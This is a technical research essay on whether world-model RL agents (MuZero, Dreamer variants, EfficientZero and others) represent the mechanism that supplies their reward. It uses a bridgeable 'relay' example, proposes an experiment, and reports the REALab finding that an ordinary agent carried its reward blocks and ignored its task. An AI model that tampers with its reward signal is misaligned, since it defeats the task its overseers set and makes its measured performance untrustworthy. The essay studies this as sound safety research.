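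Designers can avoid the problem by giving the model a separate input for the mechanism. In Minecraft, a vector records which milestones Dreamer has reached, and Dreamer processes it with a separate encoder and decoder for numerical inputs. An item's entry in that vector doesn't depend on how much of the image the item takes up, although the latent state still has to represent it along with the trees and sky.

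### A visible relay that never changes

If the lamp is dark in every image, the decoder can store a dark lamp in its weights and draw it each time, so the latent state does not need to represent the lamp or the relay. In the same way, a value-equivalent model absorbs the fixed reward code into its weights.

If the camera moves as the robot turns, however, the relay enters and leaves the picture, and the model has to encode the relay's position to draw it in the right place. A probe might then recover that position from the latent state almost perfectly. The state would still have no variable for whether the relay is intact, because that never differed between images.

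When somebody bridges such a relay, the encoder receives a kind of image that was absent from its training data. Its output may reflect the lit lamp, or it may be the same as for a dark lamp, in which case the decoder draws a dark lamp. Neither the decoder nor the reward predictor was trained on the difference. Accurate reconstruction of the training scenes is therefore poor evidence that a model can represent a changed mechanism.

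### A relay out of view

If the relay is inside a closed cabinet, the images are the same whether it is intact or bridged. Representing the relay's condition therefore does not reduce the reconstruction loss. Only the reward and value losses can favour representing it, so Dreamer is in the same position as MuZero.

However, Dreamer's recurrent state can keep a record of the action "bridge" for longer than the 32 steps in MuZero's input. The representation loss penalises only information that comes from a new observation, so storing an action does not increase this loss. Errors in predicted reward train the sequence model to keep that record.

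Those errors can propagate back at most 64 steps, the length of a training sequence. Hafner and colleagues also store latent states in the replay buffer and use them to start later training sequences, so a memory can carry over from one sequence to the next. But a sequence that begins 100 steps after the bridging provides no gradient that could teach the model to form the memory. The model has to learn that from sequences that contain both the action and its rewards.

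### How the relay looks and what it does

A model can reconstruct the relay perfectly and still predict reward as if the relay made no difference. Suppose a supervisor stops the recording as soon as the lamp lights, without marking the episode as finished. Each bridging attempt then leaves exactly one image with a lit lamp. In that image the box is out of place, and the reward is 0 because the relay was intact before the action.

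The decoder can't draw these images without a variable for the lamp, and the dynamics predictor learns that "bridge" turns the lamp on. The reward predictor can ignore the lamp, because the rule "1 if the box is in place, otherwise 0" fits every record. If the model simulates "bridge" followed by "wait", it shows a lit lamp and predicts rewards of 0 and 0. The environment would give 0 and 1. Bridging looks like a wasted step in this model, so the agent keeps working. In terms of the grades, the model has a variable that tracks the relay and predicts which action changes it, but does not use that variable to predict reward.

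Video makes this combination more likely, because it can show a mechanism without any rewards attached. When Hafner and colleagues gave Dreamer 4 all 2,541 hours of video but the actions for only 100 of them, its predictions recovered 85 per cent of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of image accuracy, and all of it on another. They also withheld every action from two regions of the game that look quite different from the rest, and the model recovered 76 and 80 per cent of the benefit there. A model trained this way might learn from footage of technicians what a bridged relay looks like, and perhaps predict the effect of its own action on one, but the footage would contain no information about how bridging affects the model's reward.

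In such a case, the decoder makes the link between the lamp and the reward easier to learn. Suppose one recording runs a step longer and shows a lit lamp, a box out of place and a reward of 1, so the rule about the box no longer fits. DreamerV3's latent state already represents the lamp, so its reward predictor, a small network with a single hidden layer, can learn the link by changing how it weighs an existing variable. MuZero's encoder would have to learn to detect the lamp's four pixels from the same few rewards.

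A reward predictor that uses the lamp may still have learned the wrong cause. The bridged relay turns on the lamp, much as the score in memory determines the digits on an Atari screen. If somebody unscrews the bulb, the reward stays at 1, but a model that relies on the lamp predicts 0. Such a model could pass the editing test for the lamp and still fail when an experimenter changes the relay and the lamp separately.

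### The cost and use of irrelevant detail

MuZero's designers complained that reconstruction wastes capacity on irrelevant detail. In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) accept that the reconstruction loss is essential to Dreamer's performance, but argue that it can also make the model miss elements crucial to the task. When they replaced the backgrounds of simulated robot tasks with unrelated real-world videos, DreamerV3 concentrated on background details, while their version, which learns without reconstruction, performed better. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) repeats the complaint, but adds that Dreamer variants without reconstruction had until then consistently done worse on challenging benchmarks.

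The arithmetic used for the lamp also explains this effect. Suppose a video fills half of the 64 by 64 image, and its colour values typically differ by 0.2 from the model's best guess. Failing to encode the video adds $\frac{1}{2} \times 6{,}144 \times 0.04 \approx 123$ to the reconstruction loss per image, about 80 times as much as leaving out a lamp that is lit half the time. A latent state with too little room for both will probably keep the video. The model can therefore omit a visible, varying relay if the background is busy enough.

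Defenders of reconstruction reply that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. The reward shows what matters for the current task and data, and both can change. Hafner and colleagues suggest that because Dreamer learns mainly from reconstruction, later versions could first train on data without rewards. Dreamer 4 does so, and its results support the defenders' argument. Hafner and colleagues trained several policies to imitate the human players. The policy that started from the video model did better than one trained from scratch and one built on Gemma 3, a model pre-trained on far more images and text. What the video model learned before it received any reward was useful for 20 tasks.

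Value-equivalent and reconstruction-based models can differ in whether they represent the relay. For an agent that has only worked and waited, a flickering lamp on the wall and a lamp on the relay are equally useless for predicting reward, so a value-equivalent model can drop both. A reconstruction-based model with enough capacity keeps both, as long as they vary. If the agent later receives a reward with the relay bridged and the box out of place, its model already contains the variable needed to account for that reward.

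## Models that predict their own encodings instead of pixels

Like MuZero's model, many newer models have no decoder. In addition to reward, value and policy targets, they learn to predict how their own encoder will represent the next observation. The encoder computes that target from the image, so something in the image can shape the model even if it doesn't affect reward.

Whether a model is reconstruction-based depends on which losses shape its latent state, not on whether it has a decoder. In MuDreamer, for example, Burchi and Timofte attach a decoder so that people can see what the latent state contains, but they block its gradients, so it doesn't affect the rest of the model.

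### Latent prediction and collapse

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, use a simple form of latent prediction. Their encoder $h$ turns an observation $o_t$ into a latent state $z_t$, and a dynamics network $d$ computes the next latent state from $z_t$ and the action. Training reduces the gap between that prediction and the encoding of the real next observation:

$$\lVert d(z_t, a_t) - \text{sg}(h(o_{t+1})) \rVert^2$$

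This loss has a trivial solution, which researchers call collapse. If the encoder outputs the same vector for every image, the dynamics network can predict that vector perfectly, and the latent state contains no information.

The relay example shows a milder version. Suppose the camera sees the box and the relay's lamp, and the encoder records each as 0 or 1. The lamp depends only on the agent's own actions, so a good model predicts it without error. After "work", the box is in place six times in ten, so the best prediction of the box has a mean squared error of 0.24. Prediction error alone therefore favours leaving out the box, even though the reward depends on it. It doesn't favour recording the lamp either, because an encoder that always outputs the same vector also has an error of 0.

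The stop-gradient operator, sg, prevents training from reducing the error by changing the target. But the constant solution still has a loss of 0, so designers add other protection. Hansen and colleagues train the same latent state to predict reward and value, which is impossible with a constant vector. This protects only the information that affects reward and value in the data. If no record shows a bridged relay producing reward, the encoder can drop the lamp and still keep everything required to predict reward and value in those records.

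Other protections act on the encoding itself. MuDreamer uses batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its average and spread across a batch of examples. When Burchi and Timofte removed it, the encoder's output became constant on some tasks. Many designs also randomly shift the training images, although this can push a small object out of the picture.

DreamerV3 already predicts its own encodings, because its dynamics loss compares a prediction with the encoder's output. The decoder keeps that output informative. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) trained a model of this kind without reconstruction or a replacement for it. The model scored 3.2 per cent in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, compared with a published 14.5 per cent for DreamerV3.

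### Adding latent prediction to reward and value

In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) extended MuZero to create EfficientZero. It is the clearest test of what latent prediction adds. They argue that MuZero's losses provide too little training signal for the dynamics function when data are scarce, because reward is a single number and often sparse, and value targets are noisy. They add a consistency loss that pulls each simulated latent state, up to five steps ahead, towards the encoding of the screen that followed.

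EfficientZero learned to play 26 Atari games from about two hours of play each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, it averaged 1.943. Without the consistency loss, it averaged 0.881, the largest drop from removing any of its three changes to MuZero.

Ye and colleagues then froze the trained networks and fitted a decoder to the latent states. The decoder reconstructed the current screen well whether or not the network had trained with the consistency loss. It could recover the basic picture from simulated states, which the dynamics function produces, only if the network had trained with that loss. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to a mismatch between the encoder's latent states and the simulated ones, so the simulated states may still contain the information in a form the decoder can't read.

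A MuZero-style model might therefore encode a lit lamp from the real image but lose that information once planning begins. If the encoder records the lamp, the consistency loss trains the dynamics function to keep that information in its predicted states, even if no reward in the data depends on it.

EfficientZero also adds a recurrent network that reads the simulated latent states in order and predicts the sum of the rewards so far. This network has its own memory, which could hold a record of "bridge" that a probe of the latent state would miss, so an experimenter looking for the relay should check both. The value prediction still depends on the latent state alone.

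TD-MPC2 outperformed DreamerV3 in all four groups of the 104 simulated control tasks it was tested on. In most of these tasks, the agents received measurements of positions and speeds, which contain little irrelevant detail to discard. On ten tasks with camera images, the two systems performed about equally well.

### Predicting the agent's own actions

MuDreamer's model predicts reward, value and whether the episode continues, and it keeps Dreamer's dynamics loss. It also predicts the action that led from the previous latent state to the new image.

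Suppose the agent in the relay example waits or bridges equally often when the relay is intact. Both actions leave the box out of place and earn 0 on that step, so only the lamp shows which one the agent chose. A model that ignores the lamp has an action-prediction loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats on each such step, and a model that uses it can reduce this loss to 0. If a technician instead switches the lamp at random times, the lamp gives no information about the agent's action, so this loss does not train the model to encode it. Action prediction therefore favours encoding the visible links that the agent can affect, which are the links the wireheading argument relies on. If the agent never bridges, action prediction does not train the model to encode the lamp.

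Removing action prediction lowered MuDreamer's mean score on 20 simulated robot tasks from 784.7 to 648.0, and removing value prediction as well lowered it to 505.4.

### Three Dreamer variants from March 2026

Three papers replaced Dreamer's reconstruction loss with different losses on encodings. R2-Dreamer, from Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, compares the latent state with the encoder's embedding of the same image. A simple linear layer converts the latent state into a vector of the same size as the embedding. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, across a batch, between number $i$ in the converted vector and number $j$ in the embedding. The loss is

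$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

The left-hand sum is small when matching numbers rise and fall together. A number that never changes has a correlation of 0 and adds a penalty of 1, so collapse increases the loss. The right-hand sum, which has a small weight $\alpha$, penalizes redundancy between different numbers.

*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) presents NE-Dreamer, which applies the same formula to the next image. A transformer takes the latent states and actions so far and predicts the next embedding.

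The difference in timing affects what the latent state has to contain. Suppose one number in the embedding records the lamp.

- If the lamp switches at random on one step in a hundred, its present condition predicts the next one with a correlation of 0.98. Encoding the lamp reduces NE-Dreamer's penalty for this number from 1 to 0.0004.
- If the lamp is lit or dark at random on every step, its present condition doesn't help to predict the next one, and NE-Dreamer's penalty stays at 1 whatever the latent state contains. R2-Dreamer's penalty still falls to 0, because its latent state already includes information from the image.

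The loss standardises every number in the embedding. Once one of those numbers represents the lamp, the lamp no longer gets less weight than the wallpaper for covering only four pixels. But both designs block gradients into the target embedding, so the loss doesn't directly train it to represent the lamp.

Dreamer-CDP also predicts the next image's embedding. Dreamer's usual codes are random samples from small sets, which Hauri and Zenke suspect make poor targets. They add a stage before the sampling step that computes a continuous, deterministic embedding, and train the model to predict that embedding's direction. To avoid collapse, they stop gradients into the target and give the predictor a higher learning rate so it keeps up with the encoder.

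The table compares these models and MuDreamer with DreamerV3. R2-Dreamer's and NE-Dreamer's results come from learning curves, so their entries are in words.

| Model | Test | Result compared with DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| MuDreamer | 20 simulated robot tasks, mean score | 784.7 against 739.6 |
| MuDreamer | The same tasks with video backgrounds | 517.0 against 83.6 |
| MuDreamer | 26 Atari games, relative to human score | Mean 126% against 112%, median 43% against 49% |
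| MuDreamer | Crafter score | 7.3% against 14.5% |
| R2-Dreamer | 20 simulated robot tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks | Similar |
| R2-Dreamer | Five robot tasks with very small objects | Clearly better |
| NE-Dreamer | 20 simulated robot tasks | Similar or slightly better |
| NE-Dreamer | Four 3D tasks that require memory and navigation | Clearly better |
| Dreamer-CDP | Crafter score | 16.2% against 14.5% |
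| Dreamer-CDP | Total reward in Crafter | 9.8 against 11.7 |

Dreamer-CDP's higher score in Crafter is weak evidence of an improvement. With seven runs, the difference has a p-value of 0.10, and the agent collected less reward than DreamerV3. The two measures can differ because the Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements. When Hauri and Zenke stopped reward gradients from shaping the latent state, the score fell only to 12.7 per cent. As with DreamerV3, a loss that doesn't involve reward gave the latent state most of the information the agent needed.

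R2-Dreamer's result with small objects bears more directly on the lamp. Morihira and colleagues shrank objects in the tasks, for example reducing a ball to a twelfth of its usual size, and their model did much better than DreamerV3. Adding random image shifts made their model worse. Every shrunken object was essential to its task, though, so reward and value losses also favoured encoding it. The experiment doesn't test whether the model would encode a small lamp that has never affected reward. R2-Dreamer also trained 1.59 times as fast as the team's own version of DreamerV3.

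When Bredis and colleagues trained NE-Dreamer to predict the present embedding instead of the next one, it lost almost all of its improvement on the memory tasks. They also fitted decoders to frozen latent states. In the examples they show, NE-Dreamer's states kept the relevant object from one step to the next, while in DreamerV3's and R2-Dreamer's the object appeared and then faded. A robot that looks away from the relay and back again needs that kind of memory to predict whether the lamp will be lit. Bredis and colleagues leave open whether their method can match reconstruction where fine visual detail matters.

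### Predictable, unpredictable and hidden mechanisms

A reward mechanism can be visible and predictable, like a lamp that lights after the agent takes the action "bridge" and stays lit. If the encoder records whether the lamp is lit, latent prediction trains the model to keep track of this in simulated futures. Reconstruction directly trains the encoder to record it, and so does action prediction if the agent sometimes takes the "bridge" action.

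A visible mechanism can also be unpredictable. Suppose a loose contact bridges the relay on random steps, for one step at a time, and lights the lamp each time. Predicting the next encoding does not train a model to record whether the relay is bridged now. Reconstruction does, as does R2-Dreamer's comparison with the present embedding. The reward loss does too, because a lit lamp means that the next action will earn a reward of 1 even if the agent waits. No model can predict which later steps will be rewarded this way. MuZero, EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 simulate a single future without random draws, while the Dreamer variants can sample different futures.

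The tests with video backgrounds are the best available evidence on details that are visible, hard to predict and irrelevant to reward. Burchi and Timofte used footage of driving cars as the background. A decoder fitted to MuDreamer reconstructed the robot's body against a plain or blurry background, while DreamerV3's reconstructions lost the body. Two other decoder-free agents had mean scores of 445.2 and 372.8, so the advantage over DreamerV3 doesn't depend on action prediction alone. The DreamerV3 score comes from Burchi and Timofte's own version of the system. Morihira and colleagues expect R2-Dreamer to handle moving backgrounds too, but haven't tested it. R2-Dreamer's loss gives less reason to expect this, because the latent state has to match whatever the embedding contains.

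Latent prediction, like reconstruction, doesn't help a model represent a relay in a closed cabinet, because bridging the relay doesn't change the image. TD-MPC2 also lacks the recurrent state that Dreamer's variants can use to store the action "bridge". It can carry the action forward within a simulated plan but loses it when it encodes the next real observation.

In the table below, "derived" marks what follows from the training objective, and "measured" marks experimental results. The measured results concern ordinary objects, screens and backgrounds, because none of the experiments varied the process that provides reward.

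| Reward mechanism | Value-equivalent | Reconstruction-based | Latent-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible and predictable | Derived: represented only if it affects reward, value or policy targets. Measured: a decoder could not redraw the screen from simulated states (EfficientZero without its consistency loss). | Derived: represented if it varies and changes enough of the image. Measured: DreamerV3 did worse than R2-Dreamer when important objects were tiny. | Derived: carried into simulated states if the encoder records it. Measured: a decoder could redraw the basic screen from simulated states (EfficientZero). |
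| Visible and unpredictable | Derived: present condition represented only if it affects those targets. Not measured. | Derived: present condition represented, unless other detail crowds it out. Measured: DreamerV3 drew video backgrounds and lost the robot. | Derived: predicting the next encoding gives no reason to represent it, but matching the present one does. Measured: MuDreamer blurred video backgrounds and kept the robot. |
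| Hidden | Derived: only reward, value and policy losses favour representing it. Not measured. | Derived: only reward and value losses favour representing it. Not measured. |

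## What studies of trained models have found

A trained network may fail to learn a variable that its loss favours, or keep one that its loss doesn't require, so it helps to look inside trained models. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers who did this mostly studied MuZero in small control tasks, board games and a few Atari games. A 2026 study examined models that generate images, including DreamerV3's. All of this work looked at ordinary parts of a task, such as cars, stones and balls, so it provides only indirect evidence about whether models represent the process that provides reward.

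### What MuZero's latent states contain

In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. Its position and velocity fully describe the state of the task. De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained MuZero on this task with a latent state of four numbers. They encoded every combination of position and velocity and plotted the resulting latent states in three dimensions. The grid of positions and velocities was bent and stretched but largely recognisable, although neither quantity is among MuZero's training targets. States with similar values lay close together.

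The latent state varies with both position and velocity, so this is grade 2 evidence for both. But both affect how soon the car gets out, so training on value targets alone would encourage the network to encode them, and a latent state of four numbers has plenty of room for two variables. The task has no irrelevant variables that the network could have dropped.

De Vries and colleagues also traced one recorded run in two ways. They encoded each observation in turn, and then they encoded only the first observation and used the dynamics function to simulate the later states from the recorded actions. The two methods should give the same states, but in repeated experiments the simulated states lay in a different region of the latent space. Nothing in MuZero's loss requires the two to match. A probe fitted to encoded states could therefore miss a relay variable in simulated states, so an experimenter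 needs to fit a separate probe to each. Ye and colleagues suspected the same mismatch in their MuZero-style model.

The simulated states were still useful. De Vries and colleagues showed their agents an observation only once every set number of steps and had the model simulate the states in between. All versions kept solving Mountain Car with one observation every ten steps. One version, which had an extra loss that pulled simulated states towards encoded ones, kept solving it with gaps of up to 200 steps. These results come from a single run of each version.

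In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) added a reconstruction loss to MuZero in five environments: a small version of Ms. Pacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and three tasks controlling simulated bodies. Scores began to rise sooner in four of the five, and the model became slightly more accurate, but the agents' final performance hardly changed. Two MuZero agents can therefore perform about equally well even if one has a more accurate model.

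A trained MuZero agent depends on its model less than one might expect from its design. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents with search in eight tasks, then switched the search off and took actions directly from the policy network. The median score was still 90.3 per cent, on a scale where 0 is an untrained agent and 100 is full MuZero.

Guei and colleagues trained MuZero together with a decoder on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoder's gradients shaped the latent state. They were weighted heavily in the Atari games, where training also used a consistency loss like EfficientZero's. The results are therefore for a hybrid of MuZero and a reconstruction-based model. The decoder accurately reconstructed the stones from encoded states of familiar games. It got most outlines right in the Atari games, but the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were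 blurry and the ball in Breakout was missing.

The agent's latent state probably contained information about the ball even though the decoder didn't draw it. The agent averaged 359 points in Breakout, which is hardly possible without that information. The decoder probably left the ball out because it covers so few pixels that drawing it barely affects the loss. If a decoder left out a small lamp, that would likewise be weak evidence that the latent state lacks the relay's condition.

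After several simulated steps, the on-screen scores also tended to blur. The digits are the part of the picture most closely tied to the reward, but the reward prediction comes from a separate output, so a blurred score doesn't imply a wrong prediction. Guei and colleagues measured the error in that output too. In Pong, it rose in regular spikes because the timing of the predicted rewards did not match that of the received ones.

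Their most relevant result for the relay comes from Gomoku. MuZero's search can simulate moves after the game has ended, and in one search tree White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The predicted value still favoured Black. Over 500 games, predicted values stayed accurate for about ten simulated steps past the end. A finished game resembles a bridged relay because its outcome is fixed whatever happens on the board afterwards, and the latent state preserved that outcome. MuZero's original design trains this directly by treating the end of a game as a state that repeats. This suggests that the architecture can reach grade 3 for a lasting change that appears in its training data, although here the latent state preserved the result of a game, not the condition of an evaluator.

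### Accuracy on unfamiliar actions

Grade 4 concerns actions that an agent may seldom take, such as "bridge". He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how accurate MuZero's model is for such actions. They trained 30 agents with different random seeds on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and 20 on Breakout. For a given state and sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the rewards that the sequence really earns with the rewards that the model predicts:

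$$\left| \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k \hat{r}_{t+k} \right|$$

In the relay example, suppose a model predicts 0 for both "bridge" and "wait". With a discount factor of 0.9, the sequence "bridge, wait, wait" really earns $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$, so the error is 1.71.

He and colleagues first tested the models on the agents' own policies, which had produced the training data. Errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily up to the longest ones tested, which were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. This is good evidence for grade 1 over a few steps, but it also means that the models are not strictly value equivalent even for these policies.

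They then took every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other tasks, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. Cart Pole has two actions, so each state has 256 sequences. In all three tasks, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This trend seemed to strengthen with training, possibly because the policy became more deterministic. Models from early in training also made large errors about the agent's later, better policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This was less clear in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

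To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran the search once with the policy network's guesses guiding which actions to simulate, as MuZero normally does, and once with every action given the same initial weight. They replaced the value network's estimates with simulated random play so that the result depended on the model. Without the policy network's guidance, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance, it improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search with the true rules did, and it was no better than the policy network in Breakout.

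The guidance helped partly by keeping the search on actions for which the model was accurate. In Cart Pole, guided simulations had smaller value errors than unguided ones. This protects an agent from false predictions about actions it has never tried, but it also leaves the model's errors about an action like "bridge" uncorrected.

Hamrick and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of their small Pac-Man game and tested them on new ones. When the agents searched with the real simulator, more search correlated with higher scores (rank correlation 0.25 for mazes of the same kind as in training and 0.33 for mazes of a different kind). When they searched with the learned model, more search correlated with lower scores (−0.54 for both kinds). A new maze is a milder change than a broken evaluator, since the walls are visible and the rules stay the same.

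### Strong agents with weak image models

He and colleagues suggested that models with a reconstruction loss might generalise better from little data, because images provide a richer training signal than rewards. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) later tested five models that train on images. These were DreamerV3; DIAMOND, which generates frames by diffusion; TWISTER and STORM, which use transformers; and Simulus, which predicts compressed pieces of images. Lu and colleagues reproduced each agent on 100,000 steps of Pong, with results comparable to the published ones, and then froze its world model.

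Lu and colleagues first let each frozen model generate the game on its own. A separate controller, trained in real Pong, chose an action from each generated frame, and the model produced the next frame. All five models made visible errors. In the examples they show, DreamerV3's ball disappeared and DIAMOND lost the player's paddle. TWISTER's ball bounced off the paddle incorrectly, Simulus's ball reversed direction for no reason, and STORM's paddle failed to respond to actions.

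Next they trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using the agent's usual learning method, and tested it in the real game. The "new policy" column below shows the results. Pong returns range from −21, a shut-out loss, to 21. The last two columns come from a further experiment.

| Model | Original agent | New policy | Image policy, usual losses | Image policy, extra ball loss |
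|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

In Pong, every new policy did far worse than the agent whose model it had learned in. Across 26 Atari games, the new policy scored lower than the original agent in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. Lu and colleagues left DIAMOND out of this test because of the computation it required.

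Lu and colleagues suggest that such a model can still produce a good agent because, during normal training, it only has to be right near the agent's present behaviour, and new data correct it whenever the policy moves to a new region. They tested this by freezing the models at various points while the policy continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND then got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no consistent pattern. The explanation therefore accounts for only part of the gap.

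In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues retrained the models on one fixed set of recordings, with and without an extra loss equal to the average error over the ball's pixels alone, so that the ball's small size made no difference to this loss. They then trained policies directly on the generated images. The extra loss raised the mean return for four of the five models, by between 5.8 and 12.0 points. The exception was STORM, whose main fault was its poor response to actions, which drawing the ball better doesn't fix.

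These results are relevant to grade 4, though they concern the ball and paddle rather than an evaluator. The ball is visible, moves constantly and determines every reward in Pong, yet simulated actions still had the wrong effects on it. The same training incentives would favour representing a visible relay that varied in the data, but a trained model might still misrepresent it. The evidence is limited because each original agent comes from a single training run, and a poor policy could reflect errors in the predicted rewards as well as in the predicted events. Lu and colleagues also did not test MuZero, so the suggestion that reconstruction generalises better remains open.

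The remedy would be hard to extend to reward mechanisms because it requires a person to say which object matters and where it is in the image. Lu and colleagues point out that it doesn't naturally extend to rules or physical mechanisms with no location in the image, and a relay in a closed cabinet is one such mechanism.

### Details that matter little to reward

Reconstruction-based models are expected to keep visible details that do not affect reward. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) repeats this expectation, and *CausalDreamer* (2026) cites benchmarks with moving backgrounds as evidence that irrelevant detail enters the latent state.

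Scores on those benchmarks show that irrelevant detail can harm performance, but not which details a latent state contains. A brief search of preprints found no study that probes Dreamer's latent state for objects with little effect on reward. The nearest evidence is the pictures that Burchi and Timofte, and later Bredis and colleagues, decoded from Dreamer variants. Those pictures concern backgrounds and objects that the task requires.

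*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* also argues that helping an agent act is a stronger test of a world model than probing its representations. That may be true if the aim is to build a useful agent. But Lu and colleagues found successful agents whose models lost the ball, so an agent's success is weak evidence of what its model contains.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) uses a training method that would suit such a test. The method first trains Dreamer-type models without letting the task's reward shape the latent state. A separate predictor learns to predict the reward from that state. In experiments with several tasks, each reward has its own predictor. The method works with DreamerV3's reconstruction loss and with the losses of R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer. An experimenter could define a new reward that is 1 when a certain lamp is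 lit, using a lamp that never mattered before. If a predictor could learn that reward from the frozen latent state, the state would contain information about whether the lamp is lit, which is grade 2.

### Agents that could change their own reward

In the benchmarks so far, no agent could reach the evaluator. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated 3D world in which an agent can. The agent walks around and collects apples. A program computes the reward but has no protected channel for sending it. Instead, it stores the reward as the distance between two blocks in the world, and the agent receives whatever reward that distance indicates.

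The program writes each reward as the distance between two blocks, a base and a block that it moves. To write a reward of 1, it places the movable block one unit from the base's original position. If the agent has dragged the base five units in the opposite direction, the distance is 6. Every later reward is also 5 too high, because the program keeps measuring from the original position, so dragging the base resembles bridging the relay. If the agent pushes the movable block instead, the program puts it back at the next step, so the push resembles a fault that lasts one step.

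Kumar and colleagues summarise experiments with three agents from *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). In the task, small apples are worth 1, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor.

- An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, whose reward was the change in its score, went straight to the blocks and carried them about. It ignored the apples.
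- An agent that learned to imitate demonstrated actions, which it also read from such blocks, collected apples and left the blocks alone.
- An agent that chose each action to get the highest immediate rating from an adviser mostly collected apples. When apples brought it close to the blocks, it picked them up.

Kumar and colleagues don't describe a learned world model in any of their three agents. The ordinary agent could have learned to carry the blocks by trial and error, since large rewards followed whenever it did. Its behaviour is strong evidence that tampering can emerge from training, but it doesn't show which of the four grades any model belongs to. Kumar and colleagues measure the difference between the number written and the number read, and say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the mechanism working.

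The other well-known test bed is the grid of rocks and diamonds from Everitt and colleagues, but their formal analysis concerns incentives, not what a trained network would learn.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes that agents with a world model judge imagined futures with their current reward model, so that they have no incentive to change their reward function. Testing this on a MuZero or Dreamer agent would require a learned world model and an evaluator that the agent can change. A brief search of preprints found no experiment that combines the two, and no study that has probed a trained world model for the process that provides its reward.

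### An experiment with the relay

A small image environment based on the relay example could fill this gap. Each 64 × 64 pixel image would show the box, a relay with an 8 × 8 pixel lamp that lights when the relay is bridged, and a decoy lamp of the same size. A fourth action, "flip", would light the decoy permanently and otherwise do the same as "wait". The agent could see, predict and control both lamps equally well, but only the relay's lamp would be related to reward. In a second version, a cabinet would hide the relay and its lamp.

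All models should learn from the same recordings, since agents that collected their own data would explore differently. A scripted policy could work on 60 per cent of steps, flip on 2 per cent and wait on most of the rest. In recordings with bridging, it would also bridge with a probability of 2 per cent per step until the relay is bridged. With episodes of 50 steps, about 64 per cent of episodes then include bridging, and 36 per cent of all steps begin with a bridged relay. A model that predicts reward from the action alone then has a mean squared error of at least 0.206, compared with 0.092 for one that also has the relay's condition, which makes the difference easy to measure.

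A third set of recordings would stop at the first image of a lit relay lamp, so it would never show how bridging affects reward.

MuZero and Dreamer differ in much more than their losses, so the main comparison should use one architecture. Plain MuZero would be the value-equivalent model. Adding Hamrick and colleagues' reconstruction loss to the same network would give the reconstruction-based model, and adding EfficientZero's consistency loss instead would give the latent-prediction model. MuZero can learn from fixed recordings because its reanalyse procedure reruns the search on old data to produce new targets. DreamerV3 could serve as an extra comparison, since its recurrent state lasts for the whole episode.

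The experimenter would run the tests for the four grades on each trained model. They should fit separate probes for the relay and the decoy, in both encoded and simulated states. If the recordings contain no images of a bridged relay, the experimenter has to make them by hand. Lighting the relay's lamp without bridging the relay would show whether the reward prediction depends on the lamp or the relay.

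The losses lead to the predictions below, assuming that training succeeds and the encoder has enough capacity.

| Relay and recordings | Plain MuZero | With reconstruction | With latent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, with bridging | Grade 4 | Grade 4 | Grade 4 |
| Visible, stopped when the lamp lights | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 2 if the encoder records the lamp |
| Visible, without bridging | Grade 1 | Grade 1 | Grade 1 |
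| Hidden, with bridging | Grade 4 for the agent's own bridging, for up to 32 steps | The same | The same |
| Hidden, without bridging | Grade 1 | Grade 1 | Grade 1 |

The three losses should differ on the decoy in every row, but on the relay only in the recordings that stop early. Plain MuZero can drop the decoy, reconstruction favours keeping it, and latent prediction keeps it if the encoder records it. If plain MuZero kept the decoy as reliably as the relay, the arguments from value equivalence would be a poor guide to what networks discard.

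MuZero's input covers only the last 32 steps. In about 29 per cent of episodes with bridging allowed, the agent bridges so early that the action drops out of the input before the episode ends. DreamerV3 should therefore do better than all three versions of MuZero when the relay is hidden. A model without past rewards in its input cannot pass the test in which the relay is hidden and somebody has bridged it by hand, so if one passes, there is an error in the experiment.

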